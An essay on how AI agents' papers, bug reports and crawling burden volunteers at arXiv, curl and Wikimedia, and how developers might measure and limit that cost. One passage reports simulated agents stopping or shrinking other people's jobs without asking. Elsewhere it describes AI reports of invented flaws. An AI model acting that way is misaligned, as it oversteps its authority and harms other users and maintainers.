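An AI agent can write a research paper or a bug report in minutes and send it to a stranger, who may need hours to deal with it. The stranger is usually a non-user, and the tests in today's system cards barely measure the time they lose. Some organisations that receive such material have published figures detailed enough to design a review around.

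### What AI output costs the people who receive it

arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that 40,363 arrived in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier and 9,869 in September 2016. The latest batch also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it.

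Since October 1, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap and had already tried other measures, including endorsements for new authors and year-long bans for careless AI-written work (Gault, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors take up so much of the moderators' time that good papers can wait for days or weeks. So the delays can also affect authors who have never used AI.

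Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3% a month. The cap may have slowed the growth, though one month is too short to tell. The cap doesn't address submissions from people who used to write no papers and now write one.

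Counts of papers and tickets don't show how many hours the moderators lose. The curl project has better information. curl is free software for moving data across the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Six people assess reports of security flaws in it, and they aren't paid for that work (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*). Some of them, including curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, earn a living from curl in other ways.

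Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Only about 5% of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability, so curl was spending roughly 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it confirmed.

About a fifth of the reports were "AI slop" that described invented flaws. curl asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the news site LWN. Banning submitters failed because they could open new accounts the next day. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

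Then the AI tools improved. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, but the workload has kept growing. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) recorded about ten a day for several days in October. He also notes in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that better reports take longer to check. An expert can dismiss an obvious invention quickly but has to investigate a plausible claim, so a more accurate model can take more of its recipients' time per report.

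In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that looks for flaws in open-source software, sent curl a list of 45 "security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix proposed in the last of these would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified something to fix, and the curl project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The project had asked for the scan, so the work wasn't imposed on it, but Stenberg writes that it may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

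Automated traffic can impose costs even when nobody has to read anything. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they request many obscure pages that Wikimedia has to fetch from its central data centres. Human readers mostly want popular pages, which it stores closer to them. A developer who counted only page views would have badly underestimated the cost of the bots.

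### When every user has a separate agent

Testing an agent with one user at a time can't reveal costs that appear when many agents compete for the same resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 simulated scenarios across four settings:

- researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight;
- programmers try to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline;
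- urgent patients seek appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- groups of friends or travellers place a food order or make a booking together.

In each scenario, the researchers compared one agent serving everyone, called the coordinator, with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table shows average results for two of Anthropic's models.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
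|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The clinic figures cover cases where information about a patient arrived over several calls. In the food orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

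The causes varied. In larger teams sharing the AI budget, many agents never acted at all. Some OpenAI and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so the overall score alone would have made the interference look like an improvement. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading their messages. When the software blocked payment until the agent had read them, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when the researchers changed nothing.

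The coordinator has the advantage of seeing every request at once, which may be impossible when users have different providers. Teams of agents can also do better than a coordinator. With stricter instructions about urgent bookings, Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded 95% of the time across all clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

Most of the people in these simulations were users. The routine patients who lost their appointments came closest to non-users, because they had no agent when someone else took their place. The clinic score included whether these patients got a new appointment. A review of a real agent should likewise include people who have nobody acting for them.

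### An update that triples the number of bug reports

Suppose a company sells an agent that looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers. An update lets the agent examine more code and report findings that are less certain. Maintainers need 15 minutes to check each report. All figures in this example are invented.

| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 3,000 |
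| Valid reports | 200 (20%) | 300 (10%) |
| Checking time | 250 hours | 750 hours |
| Average checking time per valid report | 1.25 hours | 2.5 hours |

The company's users are happy because they get credit for 50% more real bugs. They lose nothing when a report is rejected, so they have little reason to mind that many more now are. An A/B test would show more activity and more success.

The average of 2.5 hours makes the update look better than it is. The update added 2,000 reports, of which only 100 (5%) were valid, and maintainers spent 500 more hours on checking, or five hours per added valid report. Average and marginal damage from pollution differ in the same way.

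Five hours of checking for each added valid report may still be worthwhile. Stenberg's slides quote the security company Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, or about $72 an hour. At that rate, five hours cost $360. curl used to pay an average reward of about $1,100 per vulnerability, which suggests that a valid report can easily be worth $360.

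The conclusion changes if checking takes longer. At 1.5 hours per report, the lowest figure implied by Stenberg's 2025 estimate, each added valid report takes 30 hours of checking, which costs about $2,160. The break-even point is about 46 minutes per report. This is a rough guide, because a reward doesn't measure a fix's value to the public. Still, the company can't judge the update without knowing how long checking takes.

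Even if the benefit outweighs the burden, they fall to different people. A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the checking, but when a customer's agent scans someone else's code, the customer pays for the scan and volunteers do the checking.

### Who is affected, and what would have happened anyway

A review of this update should begin with the agent's own records, which show every project it writes to. The people affected include:

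- the maintainers who check reports;
- other people whose reports wait in the same queue;
- everyone who uses the software, who gains from fixes but loses if an overloaded maintainer misses a serious flaw.

The company should also talk to these people, which the FAA failed to do in Phoenix. It could ask the maintainers of a sample of projects, including some run by a single volunteer, how many reports they can handle.

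The next step is to set a baseline. Reports to curl were already rising quickly, so a developer who simply compared the months before and after an update would blame the agent for reports that other tools produced. The benefits need a baseline too. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the flaws in Anthropic's list if curl had not asked for the scan. If other tools would have found half of the 100 added valid reports in the example, the update contributes only 50, or one for every ten hours spent.

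### A release by project, with a limit that pauses it

To get a baseline, the company can release the update for some projects and not others. If it randomly chose users instead, both versions of the agent would send reports to the same maintainers, and the test would miss the extra work. Google's ten-city experiment randomized whole areas on different days for a similar reason.

Suppose the agent writes to 100 projects of equal size, and the company turns on the update for 20 of them. Together, those 20 get 600 reports a month instead of 200, which adds 100 hours of checking. A full release would add 500. The company should keep each project on the same version throughout the trial because a backlog, unlike a traffic jam, lasts. Almost two weeks after Anthropic's email, eleven of the bugs it reported to curl were still unfixed. Projects that share maintainers should be in the same group,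 or the extra work will also affect the comparison group.

The company could limit the trial to projects that agree to take part, as curl did with Anthropic's scanner. This is fairer, but maintainers with spare time are more likely to agree, so the trial would probably underestimate the burden on everyone else.

The maintainers' verdicts should decide which reports are valid, because the agent is a poor judge of its own work. curl already publishes these verdicts. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes labels that show whether a report is awaiting assessment, is a vulnerability or is "just a bug". A developer can use such labels to calculate how many reports were valid and how long they waited. But a report may wait a week and need only ten minutes of work, so the company should also pay some maintainers to record the time they spend. No developer seems to have published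 such figures for an AI product.

Before the trial, the company should set a limit that will pause the release if exceeded. A limit on checking time per added valid report, say two hours, would be unreliable in a small trial. The 20 updated projects should produce about 60 valid reports, and 20 similar projects without the update about 40. Chance alone could put the difference anywhere between about 2 and 38, so the measured time per added report could be anything from under 3 hours to over 50.

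The share of valid reports is easier to measure. It would be 10% (±2.4 percentage points) in the updated projects and 20% (±5.5) in the others. The company could therefore pause if the share fell below 15%, or if any project received more reports than its maintainers had said they could handle.

Recipients have already had to limit submissions. arXiv allows two papers a month, and curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests (proposed code changes) at a time. These limits shut out careful people along with careless ones. An agent's developer can do less harm to others by holding back the agent's least certain reports. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports setting the limit in advance, before good user ratings can outweigh any doubts. But no developer seems to have promised to pause a release because of costs to non-users, so this step is untested.

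### Complaints, checking before sending, and publication

Each report should name the agent and its developer and link to a complaint form that works without an account. Otherwise a maintainer can't tell whose agent sent the report, just as a resident of Sherman Oaks can't tell which app sent a car down the street. Maintainers should be able to use the form to stop all reports to their project, and the company should have to answer other complaints within, for example, a week. California's AI safety law does not require this.

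The French towns' experience gives this step only limited support, since even in Rungis, which got Waze's map corrected, people disagreed about whether the correction helped. A good complaint route would reveal problems the trial missed, but it can't replace the trial, because busy people often delete a bad report without complaining.

The company should also pay for the checking, most simply by having its own staff check reports before sending them. At 15 minutes per report and $72 an hour, checking 3,000 reports a month would cost $54,000. Maintainers would then receive about 300 reports a month, nearly all valid, and spend 75 hours on them. They would have less work than before the update and still get 50% more valid reports. In practice, the company's staff would make some mistakes and take longer than people who know the code.

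The best evidence for this approach comes from Aisle, a security company that uses AI and skilled engineers to examine curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with finding 35 vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person ever had. Its employees also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg has only praise for this cooperation, although Aisle has added to the number of flaws curl has to fix. Aisle is one company working closely with one project, so its methods may not suit an agent with thousands of customers.

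Finally, the company should publish what it predicted before the trial, what it measured and whether it paused the release. It should report the benefits and the checking time separately, and include results for small projects. An overall average could hide a volunteer who spent every weekend checking reports, just as Google's average speeds could hide roads that slowed down. Outsiders could verify some of the figures from projects with public labels.

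### Shared causes, public benefits and delay

One company's agent is rarely the only cause of an overload. Stenberg writes that every one of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and different people often run the same tools and send duplicates. A trial can separate one developer's contribution from the rest, but the combined load can still be too high. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week, and five developers each release an update that adds three hours of work. Each update passes a ten-hour limit when tested alone, but together they take fifteen hours. A developer should therefore compare the time its reports take with the time a maintainer has left after dealing with everyone else's. Only the recipient knows how much time is left, and covering every sender requires a common limit, like arXiv's.

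A review that counted only the burden on maintainers would also be one-sided. Most of curl's users don't use the agents that examine it, but they benefit whenever someone fixes a serious flaw before criminals find it. This is a strong argument for using such agents but a weaker defence of this update, because the company can keep the 100 extra valid reports and remove most of the burden by checking reports before sending them. The benefits also shrink as findings become less serious. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes AI reports about combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The maintainers can't ignore minor cases, because the rules for publishing vulnerabilities let someone else register a real one if curl refuses to.

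Another objection is that the limit is a political choice, because arithmetic can't settle how many hours of volunteers' time a better piece of software is worth. Avasthi (2026) makes a similar complaint about arXiv, where even rejected papers count towards an author's limit of two. She thinks the moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record, and she has a point that a cap can hold back good work along with bad. But having no limit is also a choice, and it lets the fastest senders decide how volunteers spend their time. Reporting hours instead of dollars would at least leave the valuation open, so maintainers and users could debate it using the same facts.

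Limiting the update to 20 projects for a month would postpone 80 of the 100 added valid reports, and an attacker might find one of those flaws first. But it would also spare the other 80 projects 400 hours of checking. The company could still report severe flaws to every project immediately. Such flaws are rare at curl, where, as of May 2026, the last vulnerability rated "high" dated from October 2023. For minor flaws, a month's delay seems acceptable in order to find out whether the update overloads the people who have to fix them.

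### Fees, liability and insurance

A charge like the one Pigou proposed could work without anyone reviewing each update. Stenberg discussed a fee for submitting a vulnerability report, which curl would return if the report was good. In the example, 2,700 of the 3,000 reports are invalid, so keeping a $20 fee for each invalid report would cover the $54,000 cost of checking them all. A user whose extra reports are only 5% valid would lose $380 in fees for each valid one, and would probably stop sending most of them.

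Stenberg pointed out that neither curl nor HackerOne, the service that handled its reports, had a way to collect a fee, and charging one seemed hostile to him in a project that wants anyone to be able to help. Charging the agent's developer instead of each person would avoid much of this, since someone who found a flaw by hand could still report it for free. But a project that keeps the money from rejected reports has a reason to reject more reports. There is a lot of room for argument over which ones to reject, since 36 of the 45 findings on Anthropic's list were real bugs that curl did not consider vulnerabilities. A flat fee for every report would remove the incentive to reject them, but the developer would also pay for good reports.

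Fees are easier to apply to web traffic, because software can count requests without judging their quality. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets a site set a price per request for AI crawlers and withhold the page from any that don't pay. This could compensate small sites for extra hosting costs if operators identify their crawlers honestly.

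Stenberg would also like companies that use curl in their products to pay for more developers. That would spread the work, and these companies clearly benefit from the fixes. But it would give the sellers of bug-finding agents no reason to send fewer bad reports. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl now asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words, which moves a little of the effort back to the sender and needs no extra funding.

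Liability works better for large harms. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability for certain harms from advanced AI, which means the developer pays even if nobody proves it was careless. He also proposed punitive damages when a system narrowly avoids causing a disaster too large for any company to pay for. But a maintainer who loses 15 minutes won't go to court over it, and American courts generally don't award damages for carelessness that costs someone only time or money. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove an AI system had harmed them, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have done little for maintainers, because their losses are too small to sue over individually.

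Insurance has the same limits. Cristian Trout, also writing in 2024, recommended that frontier AI developers carry compulsory insurance against catastrophic losses, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. Insurers would then have a reason to demand precautions. Such insurance makes sense for rare events that could bankrupt a developer. The 500 extra hours of checking recur predictably each month, so an insurer would simply charge the company for them, plus a margin. Insurance would be more useful if the agent publicly disclosed a severe flaw before anyone had fixed it and criminals used it to break into thousands of computers.
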